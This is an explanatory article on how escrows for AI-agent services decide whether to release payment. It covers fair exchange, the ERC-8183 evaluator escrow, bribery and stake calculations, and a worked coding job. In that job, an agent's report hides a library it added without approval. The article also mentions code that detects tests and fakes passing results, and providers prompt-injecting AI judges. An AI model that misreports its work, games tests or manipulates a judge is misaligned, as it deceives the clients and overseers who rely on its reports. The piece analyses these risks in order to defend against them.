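# Verifying delivery of AI agent services before escrow releases payment

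## Why an escrow between agents needs a judge

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, with little or no human supervision. Some agents control digital wallets and use them to buy data, code or analysis from other agents. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes seven protocols for this trade, a few in use and several still drafts.

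Buyer and seller are often strangers, and an agent has no legal personality, so a court is little help when one of them cheats. The usual remedy is escrow. Someone outside the deal holds the buyer's money and pays the seller when a stated event or verdict, called the release condition, occurs. If it doesn't occur, the buyer gets a refund. Between agents, the escrow is generally a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Programming an escrow to hold money is fairly easy, but finding a release condition that tracks whether the seller did the work is much harder.

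Suppose one agent, the client, offers $1,000 for a report on the European heat-pump market, and another agent, the provider, agrees to write it.

### Who can cheat

If the client pays first, the provider can keep the $1,000 and send nothing, or send twenty pages of filler. The client can also lose its money without any bad intent by the provider. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reproduces such a failure in the Machine Payments Protocol, an open standard from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo. The server accepted a payment and then returned error 503, the web's code for an unavailable service. The payment was final, and the buyer had no recoverable claim to what it had bought. The proposed repair gives the buyer an entitlement when it pays, so that the service can be delivered later without a second payment.

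If the provider delivers first, the client can read the report and keep its money. Taking the file back doesn't help the provider much, since the client may have copied it. The same analysis found a version of this problem in x402, a protocol started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that attaches payments to web requests. A server checked a buyer's validly signed voucher and released the service, but then couldn't cash the voucher because the claim exceeded the buyer's balance. Reserving the money before delivery, as an escrow does, fixes this.

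The client can lock the $1,000 in a smart contract before the provider starts, but someone still has to trigger the release. The client is a natural choice because it ordered the report and will read it, but if refusing gets it a refund, it can refuse every time and get its reports for free. If refusing only freezes the money, the client can still threaten to refuse after delivery to bargain the price down.

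One way to keep the client honest is to make refusal cost it money. In *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018) propose a contract with no third party. Buyer and seller each put down a deposit, the buyer inspects the good and sends an approval, and both get their deposits back only if the trade succeeds. They prove that with large enough deposits, honest play is the only equilibrium in which neither side gains by deviating at any stage. Their contract covers the sale of digital goods, and *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) points out that work of this kind mostly relies on a program being able to determine delivery.

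The deposit rule fails for the heat-pump report. If each side deposits $1,500 on top of the price, the client loses $1,000 by approving the report and $2,500 by refusing it, whether the report is good or twenty pages of filler. A client that considers only the money will approve either one, so a provider that expects this will send the filler. The deposit penalizes fair and unfair refusals alike because nothing in the contract can distinguish them.

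### What a smart contract can check by itself

The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* describes smart contracts as programs that follow "if this then that" logic. The conditions they can check are limited. According to the project's page on *Oracles*, the computers that run the blockchain (its nodes) agree only on true-or-false questions about data already stored there, such as whether an account's owner signed a transaction, whether the account holds enough funds, and whether the transaction is valid under the contract's rules.

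A contract cannot look up outside information itself because every node has to run the same program and reach the same result. If a contract looked up an exchange rate on a website, one node might get 3 and another 7, and the network could no longer agree on who owns what. The restriction is deliberate, and improving an individual contract will not remove it.

Within those limits, the contract for the $1,000 job can confirm that the client's money is there, that the provider's signature is genuine and that the deadline has not passed. It can also compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that anyone can calculate from a file. Changing one comma in the report changes its hash completely. Escrows usually record only a hash of the deliverable, the thing the provider hands over, because storing whole files on a blockchain is expensive. If the parties later disagree, the hash shows which file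 the provider submitted.

For some goods, a hash can also confirm that the buyer has the right product. *Fair Exchange*, a survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner of protocols for swapping electronic items, gives the example of a widely used software package, whose hash the buyer can compare with a trusted, published reference value. This works because the software exists before the sale, but nobody can publish a reference hash for a heat-pump report that hasn't been written yet.

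A contract can also verify certain cryptographic proofs, such as a proof that a specified program turned a specified input into a specified output. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives an optimistic account in which this ability lets a smart contract serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. The provider submits a "cryptographic proof of completion", and the contract verifies it and releases the payment. Xu's example is a computation task, and the approach is sound for such tasks. For the market report, the provider can prove that it ran a program, but it has no comparable way to prove that the sales figures are right or that the forecast deserves attention.

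A smart contract can get facts from outside its blockchain only through an oracle, which is any mechanism that reports them to the contract. The contract will act on a false report if it arrives in the proper form, so the parties, who chose a smart contract to avoid trusting anyone, have to trust whoever operates the oracle. This is the oracle problem. The *Oracles* page breaks it into correctness, availability and incentives, and warns that paying an operator for accurate data does not guarantee honesty, a weakness that grows with the money at stake. An oracle for a price or an election result can draw on public sources, but an oracle for the heat-pump report has only the file and the parties' disagreement about its quality.

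### Fair exchange and the third party

Computer scientists studied half of this problem, called fair exchange, long before blockchains. An exchange between two parties is strongly fair if both get what they were promised or neither gets anything of value. Weak fairness requires only that, after a failed exchange, the honest party can prove to an outside arbiter, such as a court, that it followed the protocol. Pagnia and colleagues observe that such a lawsuit is expensive and its outcome uncertain, which leaves the honest party in a dispute over a $1,000 report with almost no remedy.

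Two parties who distrust each other cannot achieve strong fairness on their own. The usual reference for this result is a 1999 paper by Pagnia and Gärtner, but a survey by Pagnia and colleagues traces the proof to Even and Yacobi in 1980. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) calls the result "a foundational truth."

Suppose, for contradiction, that a client and provider had a fair protocol with no third party, in which they exchange messages in rounds. The protocol has to end, so there is some round *n* in which the client first has enough to possess the report. The provider distrusts the client, so it will take part in round *n* only if an earlier round has already given it enough to secure the money. But then the provider could have stopped before round *n*, with the money secured and the client without the report, so the protocol is not fair. Splitting the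 deal into slices, say $50 per page, limits the possible loss to one slice but doesn't eliminate it, and it helps little when the report's value is in its conclusions.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) prove a similar impossibility for a synchronous system, in which messages arrive within a known time, so slow networks are not the cause. They show that the problem has no solution without some identified process that everyone trusts beforehand.

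A smart contract can be that process. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) describes how protocol designers replaced the third party with a program that the blockchain maintains and runs, so the parties need not trust any single firm. FairSwap, a protocol by Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, delivers a digital good if and only if the seller receives the money. *A402* (2026) does something similar for services that agents buy. The service runs inside trusted hardware, and its result goes out encrypted. To collect the payment, the provider has to complete an adaptor signature, and completing it reveals the secret that decrypts the result.

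*A402* guarantees that a client who pays receives whatever the provider encrypted, even if that is filler instead of the heat-pump report. The theory of fair exchange leaves this case open because it assumes that the item can be verified. Pagnia and colleagues' definition includes a verification function that takes an item and its description and returns "true" only when they match. They acknowledge that promises such as "high performance" are too imprecise to verify formally, that a complete formal description will often be impossible, and that validation, though part of every exchange protocol, is often neglected.

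The survey also notes that the trustee who swaps the items and the trustee who validates them need not be the same. In an agent escrow, the smart contract handles the swap well, but a separate validator, specified in the release condition, has to check the items.

### Did it run, does it pass, is it good?

A release condition can depend on whether the agreed program ran, whether the output passes a fixed test, or whether the work is good. The table sorts five ordinary jobs by what it would take to decide whether each meets its condition.

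| Task | Did the agreed program run? | Does the output pass a fixed test? | Is the work good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token swap | The blockchain runs it | Balances show the agreed amounts | Nothing further to judge |
| Bug fix | Matters little if the fix works | The test suite passes | A maintainer would accept the code |
| Translation | Matters if the client paid for a named model | Format, length, required terms | Meaning and tone survive |
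| Research report | Matters if the client paid for a named model | Links open, tables add up | The conclusions follow and are useful |
| Logo | Matters little | File type, size, colours | The client likes it |

Another survey titled *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks mainly into objective and subjective ones. Objective tasks have a checkable acceptance predicate, a rule that a program can apply to the output, while subjective tasks require judgement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses two scales. Verifiability is how hard it is to check the outcome, which is easy for a mathematical proof and hard for open-ended research. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference, as in a request to "design a compelling logo". An objective result can still be hard to verify. Whether the heat-pump market grew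 by 8% last year is a question of fact, but checking it may take as much work as writing that part of the report.

A program can run exactly as agreed and still produce work that fails every test. For example, a language model given the right prompt on certified hardware can return invented sales figures. A provider may also use another model, or a person, without telling the client and deliver an excellent report. A client that paid for an expensive model has reason to check whether the provider substituted a cheaper one, but it can't decide from that check whether to act on the report.

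Work that passes an automated test may still not be good enough to use. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, studied code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with an automated grader. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of these changes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the grader. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the software or did not fix the reported problem. An escrow that released payment whenever a change passed the grader would have paid for all of these rejected changes.

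The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the share may well be lower today. As a control, METR gave the same maintainers human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. The "roughly half" figure already allows for this. The reviewers worked without their usual automated checks, which may explain some of the rejections. Still, they turned down about a third of the work that their projects had once accepted, and a provider whose $1,000 depends on one expert's opinion runs the same risk.

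Tests are also less reliable when the provider knows them in advance. Pagnia and colleagues describe a buyer who orders a text and checks it for a list of keywords; a seller who has read the check can paste together any text that contains them. If the client's acceptance criteria, the agreed standards for the deliverable, call for five named manufacturers, three tables and thirty working links, a language model can satisfy them in a minute with a worthless report. Longer criteria make this trick harder, but no contract foresees every defect, a problem economists study as incomplete contracts.

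One response is for the client to keep splitting the task until the available methods of verification fit each piece, which Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition. This would be worth doing for the heat-pump report. The client could pay $300 for a data set with sources and $200 for calculations that anyone can repeat. The remaining $500 would buy the interpretation, which is presumably why the client ordered a report, and splitting the task doesn't help verify that part. Even *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which has agents prove formally that each step obeys the contract, acknowledges that some clauses need a judgement no formula supplies, such as whether a hotel suits a family.

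A judge can fail by accepting bad work or by failing to accept good work, and Sun and colleagues assess these separately. Soundness limits how often bad work is accepted, or sets a minimum cost for getting it accepted. Completeness means that an honest provider can get good work accepted in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. Of the 12 systems and standards for agent commerce they rated, none fully supported soundness. Seven supported it in part or under extra conditions of trust, resources or timing, and five did not establish it. Completeness applied to eight of the 12, of which four had restricted support and four had none.

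### Language models as the missing oracle

A person who knows the heat-pump trade could judge the report, but two hours of their time might cost a third of the price, and hiring an expert to check a $5 job would make no sense. A language model can read the same report for cents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "AI judge" as the oracle. The judge receives the output and the contract's constraints and returns a pass or fail, which the smart contract then executes. The paper argues that ordinary smart contracts need such a judge because they cannot assess the meaning of complex outputs.

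Builders of agent markets have also added judges to escrow. According to Mao and colleagues, the Virtuals platform's Agent Commerce Protocol holds the payment in escrow while a specialised evaluator agent decides whether the deliverable meets the terms, and the Ethereum proposal ERC-8183 makes client, provider and evaluator standard roles. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes using a judge only for disputes. The provider posts money it can lose as a stake, and the contract treats the work as accepted unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If no algorithm can resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. This saves the cost of judging every job, but the threat of a challenge is only as effective as the panel is reliable.

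All three works warn that the judge can be compromised. *Distributional AGI Safety* says in a footnote that AI judges need protection against manipulation and should come from independent bodies that undergo strict performance tests. Mao and colleagues count a compromised evaluator as a new attack surface. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists the threat of a provider using prompt injection (instructions hidden in ordinary content) to sway the AI reviewer in its favour. The provider of the heat-pump report could easily try this, because it writes every word that the judge will read.

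## The ERC-8183 job escrow and its single evaluator

When no formula can check the work, the simplest condition for releasing payment is approval by one judge whom the parties choose before the work starts. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for such an escrow. An ERC is a proposed standard for Ethereum contracts, meant to let programs by different developers work together, and this one has been a draft since 25 February 2026. It does not specify how the judge decides, but it does specify who can move the money and when, and those rules determine what each party can gain by cheating.

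### Three roles and six states

A job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, and the contract identifies each only by a blockchain address. The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and the evaluator's address. The standard offers no way to change that address later. The client can name the provider at once or collect bids first. When the two have agreed on a price, the client pays it into the contract. For the heat-pump report, the client now cannot withdraw the $1,000, and the provider can start writing.

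The job begins as Open, becomes Funded when the client pays, and becomes Submitted when the provider hands in the work. It ends as Completed, Rejected, or Expired.

| Change of state | Who can make it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Open to Funded | Client | Goes into escrow |
| Open to Rejected | Client | Nothing is in escrow yet |
| Funded to Submitted | Provider | Stays in escrow |
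| Funded to Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Submitted to Completed | Evaluator | Goes to the provider, less any fees |
| Submitted to Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Funded or Submitted to Expired | Anyone, once the deadline has passed | Returns to the client |

At submission, the provider records one 32-byte value, usually a hash of the report or a pointer to it in a distributed file store. The evaluator has to get the file another way. The contract does not check that the file exists, so a provider could submit 32 random bytes and the job would still move to Submitted. The evaluator can attach a similar value to its verdict, such as the hash of a written explanation, but it doesn't have to give a reason.

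### From Virtuals' marketplace to a draft standard

The design grew out of the Agent Commerce Protocol of Virtuals, a platform where people create AI agents and sell their services. Bryan Lim, one of the draft's four authors, is affiliated with Virtuals. According to Mao and colleagues, agents using that protocol first negotiate and sign a proof of agreement, and the escrow then holds both the payment and the deliverable until an evaluator agent gives its verdict.

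Sentinel, a company that has scored Virtuals' agents since February 2026, gives a different account. In the *ERC-8183* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum where developers discuss such drafts, it wrote that Virtuals itself handled job acceptance, validated deliveries and released payment. If so, independent evaluators were mostly planned rather than used there, and the separate evaluator address in ERC-8183 is a real change.

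Usage figures are scarce. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate by ERC-8183's drafters of over $3 million in trade between agents on Virtuals, but describe it as unaudited. The estimate supposedly covers trade "without any escrow or verification mechanism", which is hard to reconcile with the escrow that the same survey describes. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found little use of ERC-8183 on public blockchains beyond Virtuals' own platform. The trial jobs that developers reported on the forum that April ran on test networks, where the money has no value.

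### A contract as the evaluator

The evaluator's address can belong to a person, an AI agent or another smart contract. A contract can't read the heat-pump report, but it can look up a verdict that someone else has put on the blockchain. The Ethereum proposal ERC-8004 includes a validation registry for such verdicts, which come from independent checks of agents' work. It also has registries for agents' identities and for feedback from their clients.

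Suppose the client and provider agree that a consultancy must score the report at least 80 out of 100. The client sets up a small contract that holds the consultancy's address and the threshold, and creates the job with that contract as evaluator. After submitting the report, the provider's owner files a validation request that identifies the consultancy and the location and hash of the material to check. The consultancy reads the report and records a score from 0 to 100. Anyone can then call the evaluator contract, which fetches the score and completes or rejects the job.

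The provider's side names the validator in each request, so the contract must confirm that the score came from the agreed consultancy and not from a friend of the provider. It must also confirm that the request concerns this job's file, or the provider could reuse a good score from an older report. A validator can answer the same request several times, perhaps with a provisional score and then a final one, but nobody can reopen a completed job. A contract that acts on the first answer may therefore pay for a report that the consultancy later marks down. The registry itself does not impose stakes or penalties, since ERC-8004 leaves those to each validation service.

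Posting verdicts to a contract also helps when an evaluator is unreliable. Sentinel noted that a job stays in the Submitted state until the deadline if its evaluator goes offline. It suggested that evaluators store their assessments in a contract as soon as they have them, so that anyone can trigger the payment later.

Someone still has to judge the work. An operator called clawplaza, which has run a similar market outside the blockchain since December 2025, wrote in the *ERC-8183* thread that developing a reliable evaluator for research and creative work took "significant iteration". Another operator, ThoughtProof, uses at least three language models and approves the work if their agreement passes a threshold. In its own trial, three models agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and 40 of 50 borderline ones. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and a provider may be able to write a deliverable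 that all three wrongly approve.

### What the rules reward

Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can complete or reject a submitted job arbitrarily, and that their draft has no dispute resolution. Honest mistakes are also final. In an April 2026 trial that two developers described in the *ERC-8183* thread, the evaluator's software failed to read the provider's address, queried a scoring service with an empty one, received an error and rejected the job by default. Its developer said this was not "a genuine evaluation result" and asked about resetting the job, but the job was already in a terminal state. The repaired program would have rejected the job too, because the provider's wallet scored 58 out of 100 for its transaction history. Because that score describes the seller, a new provider could fail even with an excellent report.

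The developer of a rival escrow system wanted jobs to be able to return from Rejected to Funded, so that the provider could fix a small fault or another provider could try. One of the standard's implementers replied that revisions belong before submission, and that a provider who submits is saying "this is my best work". Final rejection protects providers from endless demands for changes, but it also means a provider can lose $1,000 over a missing table that would take ten minutes to add.

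An evaluator that does nothing has the same effect as one that rejects the work, because the client can take its money back once the deadline passes, even if the report arrived weeks earlier. The draft's sample implementation is slightly more lenient because its function for completing a job doesn't check the deadline. A late approval still pays the provider if nobody has claimed the refund, but a client agent can claim it within seconds of the deadline.

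The client may also name itself as evaluator. ERC-8183 argues that a provider that has started work is protected because the client cannot withdraw the money alone once the job is funded. That protection disappears when the client is its own evaluator and can again get its reports for free by refusing them. The provider can, however, see the evaluator's address and decline the job. Sentinel considers self-evaluation the right default because most jobs don't need a third party. A provider may well accept the risk on a $5 job, but for $1,000 it would be wiser to insist on another evaluator and check that it isn't the client using a second address.

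Even an honest outside evaluator doesn't fully protect the provider. The client also chooses the job's hook, an optional contract that runs before and after most actions and can block them. A malicious hook could block every attempt to approve the report until the deadline. Hooks cannot block refunds, so the client would then get the money back and keep the report. The draft advises clients to audit their hooks, but here the provider needs the audit. The reference code lets an administrator restrict hooks to an approved list, but the standard makes this safeguard optional.

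Users must also trust that administrator. In the reference code, they can raise the combined fees to 100% of the price, even for jobs clients have already funded, and can replace the contract's code.

A client agent that judges the deliveries it receives may also be too lenient. The closest measurement comes from *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a market for second-hand goods in which AI agents trade for their users. There is no evaluator, and a sale closes when the buyer and the seller both confirm it. Agents running on five models took part in 1,457 agreed sales under ordinary instructions. In 188 cases they tried to confirm a sale before the buyer had inspected the item or before the scheduled delivery, and 88 of these sales closed too early. The counts combine buyers and sellers, so they don't measure how often buyers alone confirmed too early.

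*BazaarBench* doesn't show whether client agents can recognise a bad delivery. Buyers inspected listings with a stored quality value 16,396 times, and all but 39 inspections returned a value within the seller's advertised range, even when the real item was worse or didn't exist. In runs where the tested agents had orders to exploit other traders, buyers saw a lower quality than advertised in 38 sales and cancelled 31 of them. But this is a small sample, and a low quality score is much easier to notice than a weak argument in a market report.

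### What it costs to buy a verdict

The written standard provides only for an optional platform fee. The reference code adds an evaluator fee, set as a percentage of the price, and pays it when the evaluator completes a job but not when it rejects one. With a 1% fee, the evaluator earns $10 for approving the heat-pump report and nothing for rejecting it, although a careful rejection takes at least as much reading. An evaluator therefore earns the most per hour by approving everything without reading it.

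A dishonest provider can add to that $10 by bribing the evaluator to approve, say, twenty pages of filler. The escrow holds $1,000, so the provider can offer up to about $1,000 and still profit. Suppose the evaluator has deposited a stake, and there is a 20% chance that someone later proves the approval false and the evaluator loses the whole stake.

An honest rejection earns the evaluator nothing. A false approval earns it the bribe *B* and the fee *F*, at the cost of losing the stake *S* with probability *p*. Cheating doesn't pay if

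*p* × *S* ≥ *B* + *F*, or *S* ≥ (*B* + *F*) / *p*.

With these figures, the stake must be at least (1,000 + 10) / 0.2 = $5,050, about five times the price of the job. (The reference code takes the fee out of the provider's payment, so the escrow alone would fund a bribe of $990 and the minimum would be $5,000. But a completed job also improves the provider's record, which may be worth more than $10 to it.)

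The client can also bribe the evaluator. A false rejection returns $1,000 to the client and costs the evaluator its $10 fee, so deterring it requires a stake of (1,000 − 10) / 0.2 = $4,950.

These results depend heavily on the 20% chance of detection. If the chance is 2%, the stake needed to deter a false approval rises to $50,500. Under ERC-8183, nobody reviews a job again once it is completed, so detection requires a separate process that can tell a bad report from a good one. The provider can try to bribe whoever runs that process, too.

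The stake also has to grow with the number of jobs the evaluator handles at once. An evaluator that takes bribes on ten such jobs at the same time collects $10,100 but can lose its stake only once. If each false approval has an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance that at least one is detected is about 89%, so the stake has to be around $11,300. A contract that locks a separate stake for each job avoids this calculation but ties up far more money.

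Mao and colleagues list four attacks on evaluators, one of which is bribery. Another is collusion, in which one party controls both the provider and the evaluator. An attacker can also register many fake evaluator identities (Sybils) to raise the odds that a selection procedure picks one of them. Or it can watch for a pending transaction that assigns an evaluator and get its own transaction processed first, installing a malicious evaluator.

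In the basic standard, the client names the evaluator when it creates the job, so the last two attacks, which exploit a selection procedure, matter only if an additional contract makes the choice. Collusion is possible without such a contract, because a provider's owner can advertise an evaluation service under another name and wait for a client to choose it. As a participant called agenttech explained in the *ERC-8183* thread, the job then completes normally while the client gets nothing, and reputation systems count it as a success. Mao and colleagues place theft by colluding evaluators among the more speculative of their 12 attack types. Their direct support for it is two protocol documents rather than a recorded theft.

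### Random assignment and slashable stakes

Bakugo32, a developer on the same forum, has built an extension in which the client no longer picks the evaluator. Evaluators deposit a stake and wait about 24 hours, and the contract then assigns jobs pseudo-randomly, with better odds for larger stakes. The waiting period and minimum stake make throwaway identities slower and more expensive to use, and a dishonest evaluator can lose its stake. A trial in spring 2026 worked from start to finish, but it ran on a test network where evaluators got their stake tokens free, so it did not test whether the risk of losing a stake deters dishonesty.

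Under random assignment, collusion succeeds only some of the time. A provider that secretly holds 10% of the total stake has a 10% chance of judging its own work, so if it sends filler to ten clients, it can expect to collect $1,000 once. After the nine rejections, it has lost little more than transaction fees and has a bad record, which it can escape by opening a new address. Bakugo32 argued that random assignment rules out self-judging clients altogether, but this is true only of a client's own address. A client can also put a stake behind a second address, and with 10% of the total it would get about one report in ten free.

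If the draw selects the provider's own address, the contract has to draw again. The developers settled on a limited number of redraws, perhaps three, that skip addresses already drawn. If all of them fail, the contract cancels the assignment and reports that the pool is too small. This catches a provider only if it uses the same address to act as evaluator. Bakugo32 conceded that a contract can check that two addresses differ but not that different actors control them. Forum members therefore suggested outside services that estimate whether two addresses are independent, which would add another party to trust.

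Random assignment does less against bribery. Each assignment is public on the blockchain, so the provider can approach the chosen evaluator afterwards. A panel makes this harder. If two of three evaluators must approve, a $1,000 bribe has to be split between two of them, so at least one gets $500 or less. At the same 20% chance of detection, and leaving fees aside, a stake of $2,500 each is enough. But the three stakes total $7,500, and the job's budget has to cover three readings of the report.

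### Flat fees and provider bonds

A flat fee per evaluation, whatever the verdict, would remove the reward for approving but do little against a bribe. In the example, the required stake falls only from $5,050 to $5,000, because nearly all of the temptation comes from the provider's $1,000. The flat fee matters more for unbribed evaluators, who would no longer lose $10 by rejecting filler. It still wouldn't reward them for reading carefully, because they could earn the same $10 by choosing a verdict at random.

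AgentBond, another extension proposed in the *ERC-8183* thread, requires the provider to post a bond before it accepts a job and gives the bond to the client if the provider fails. This removes much of the risk that remains under random assignment. A provider with a 10% chance of judging its own filler breaks even with a bond of about $111, since on average it loses nine bonds for every $1,000 payment it collects. With a larger bond, it loses money on average.

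The bond also raises the value of a corrupt verdict. Suppose the provider of the heat-pump report posts a $200 bond. If the report is filler, a false approval lets the provider keep the bond and collect the $1,000 payment, so the provider can offer a bribe of up to $1,200. A dishonest client can offer as much for a false rejection, because it would collect the refund and the bond. The evaluator's stake then must rise to (1,200 + 10) / 0.2 = $6,050. A bond is safest when neither side controls the evaluator, and riskiest for the provider when the client is the evaluator.

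AgentBond also lets the parties contest a result before three reviewers, and agreement between two decides the outcome. The reviewers compare the task, the agent's program and its output. Kleros, a blockchain court with human jurors, has offered similar appeals for longer. Each added step costs money. AgentBond's developer estimates that the five to seven transactions in a full job cost $10 to $30 on Ethereum's main network, which rules out small jobs, and $0.01 to $0.05 on cheaper networks built on top of it. At the time of the proposal, AgentBond ran only on a test network.

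### Underwriting

An insurer could compensate the client for a failed job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme, the Agentic Risk Standard. Lim of Virtuals is a co-author of this paper too. The scheme divides jobs by what the client has at risk before anyone can check the result. With a report or a slide deck, the client risks only the fee, and the scheme uses ordinary escrow with an evaluator. Underwriting applies when the client must also hand over other money in advance, for example to an agent that trades currencies.

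The provider asks an underwriter to cover the job. The underwriter estimates the risk, quotes a premium to the client and may demand collateral from the provider. If both accept, the contract releases the client's money and the agent makes the trade. An evaluator then compares the result with the agreement. If the policy covers a failure, the client can claim its loss up to a limit, and the provider can lose its collateral. If either side refuses, the job goes ahead only if the human client explicitly accepts the whole risk.

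For a simulation, Hua and colleagues calculate the premium as

premium = *q* × (1 − *c*) × *M* × (1 + *λ*),

where *q* is the estimated chance of failure, *c* is the share of the money that the collateral covers, *M* is the amount at risk and *λ* is a surcharge for costs and profit. The share *c* rises steeply with the estimated risk. Take a $10,000 currency trade with a 5% chance of failure, collateral for half the amount and a 20% surcharge. The provider locks up $5,000 and the client pays a premium of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10,000 × 1.2 = $300. A provider with a worse record has to post more collateral, so a bad risk becomes expensive before the client loses anything.

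The evaluator's verdict now determines the fee, the collateral and whether the client has a valid claim, so a bribe can be worth far more than the price of the job. The underwriter has a reason to look for false verdicts, because they cost it money, but it also has a reason to dispute honest claims. The simulation leaves out this conflict because it assumes the true outcome becomes known after every job.

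## A software job paid on acceptance tests

Software looks like the easiest work to pay for through escrow, because the client can write acceptance tests, which are programs that run the delivered code and compare its behavior with what the client expects. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) works through an invented job of this kind in detail. RAILS is a proposed protocol that gathers evidence about an agent's work, has several verifiers check it, and turns their verdicts into a payment instruction for an escrow.

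In the example, a company called Acme hires a coding agent for $1,500, and the agent puts up $500 as collateral. Acme's payment service charges customers twice if the same payment notice arrives twice within five seconds, and the agent has 24 hours to fix the bug. It may change files only in the payments folder, may not merge its changes into the main version of the software, and may not add outside libraries without approval. The existing tests and a new one for duplicate notices must pass. A security scan must find nothing worse than a medium risk, and an Acme engineer must approve the change.

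The agent fixes the bug and all the tests pass, but its fix uses an outside library that nobody approved. Its report to Acme reads "Issue resolved, no breaking changes."

### Six verifiers and a misled judge

Six verifiers examine the work, each with its own evidence. Each gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.

| Verifier | Evidence it relied on | Verdict | What the verdict can establish |
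|---|---|---|---|
| Scope check | Code changes | Pass (1.00) | The agent stayed in the payments folder |
| Dependency check | Code changes, list of libraries | Fail (1.00) | The agent added an outside library |
| Test receipt | Test log, security scan | Pass (0.95) | The agreed tests ran and passed |
| Language-model judge | Code changes, task description, agent's report | Pass (0.78) | A model believes the work is done |
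| Authority check | Code changes | Pass (1.00) | The agent merged nothing without permission |
| Human reviewer | Code changes | Pass (0.85) | An Acme engineer saw nothing wrong |

In this job, the engineer and the language model both missed a problem that Acme had written a rule for, although only they could detect problems that no rule covered.

RAILS ranks evidence by its origin. The agent's unsigned statement ranks lowest, and its signed statement ranks just above that. A witness's signed testimony and a receipt from an uninvolved system come next. The protocol doesn't rank these two against each other because they support different kinds of claim. An attestation from trusted hardware ranks above them, and a cryptographic proof ranks highest.

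Acme and the agent have agreed that the fee may depend only on evidence at the level of an attestation or above. Each verifier must declare what it relied on, and its verdict counts as no stronger than the weakest item on that list. Its weight in the decision is

weight = *W* if every item it relied on meets the minimum, and 0 otherwise,

where *W* is a score for the verifier's past reliability. The code changes, the test log and the scan all came from a test server running on trusted hardware, so five verifiers keep their weight. The judge also relied on the agent's report, so its weight is zero.

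The protocol checks separately whether the agent did the task and whether it obeyed the rules. The agent passes the first check but fails the second, so the escrow pays it $1,300 and withholds $200, the estimated cost of removing the library. The $500 collateral stays locked for another 24 hours in case someone appeals.

This result doesn't follow from the protocol's default, a weighted majority of verdicts. Four of the five remaining verifiers passed the work. Even if only the scope, dependency and authority checks count towards the rules, they split two to one in the agent's favour, so the agent would have passed if their weights were similar. The example works only if a single breach means failure. That rule is sensible for prohibitions, but the parties would have to agree on it beforehand.

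Excluding the judge also made no difference to the payment, because the agent had fixed the bug and the dependency check caught the library without the judge's help. Exclusion matters more when the only evidence is the agent's own word. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested nine language models as judges on 180 synthetic cases. The most lenient model accepted 96.7% of the defective jobs that had no better evidence than the agent's own report. Four models accepted none of these, but they accepted at most half of the legitimate work. In 30 pairs of identically worded jobs, one sound and one defective, no model accepted the sound job more often than the defective one. RAILS accepted no defective job with any of the nine judges because it doesn't pay on an agent's word, which means that an honest agent with no better evidence also goes unpaid.

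The exclusion works only if the judge accurately lists its evidence. A judge that reads the agent's report but leaves it off the list keeps its full weight. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose rotating verifiers and auditing their declarations, but concede that this catches patterns over many jobs, not individual cases. Acme could withhold the report from the judge, but the judge would still read any comments the agent wrote in the code. Those comments count as attested evidence because trusted hardware has signed the file containing them.

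An attestation establishes where a file came from. A log from trusted hardware can accurately record that every test passed even if the code only detects the tests and returns the expected results. Acme's only protection against that kind of cheating is the tests and rules it wrote before the work began.

### Why the contract has gaps

Acme banned new libraries but didn't require the fix to keep the checkout as fast as before or to keep card numbers out of the log files. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties don't foresee some situations, and adding a clause for others would cost more than it saves.

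Suppose Acme can think of 40 more faults, each with a 1% chance of occurring and a cost of $2,000 if it does. Writing and checking a clause for each fault would cost $50 and save $20 on average, so Acme is right to leave out all 40 clauses. But if the faults are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one occurs.

The contract leaves out other matters because nobody could prove them to an outsider. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, who developed much of the theory of incomplete contracts from the mid-1980s, distinguished between what the parties can observe and what a third party can verify. A month after the job, Acme's engineers and the agent's owner may both know that the fix is badly structured and slows down every later change. If neither a court nor a smart contract can verify this, the payment can't depend on it.

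In Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, the owner of an asset decides what happens to it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Both sides know this in advance, so it affects how much each is willing to invest. Acme owns the software, so it can rewrite the tangled code, but it doesn't control the money in escrow. In an ERC-8183 job, the evaluator controls that money and can reject the work for a fault the contract doesn't mention. An escrow that pays automatically when the tests pass removes the evaluator's discretion and resolves every gap in the provider's favour, since the provider gets paid regardless of anything the tests don't check.

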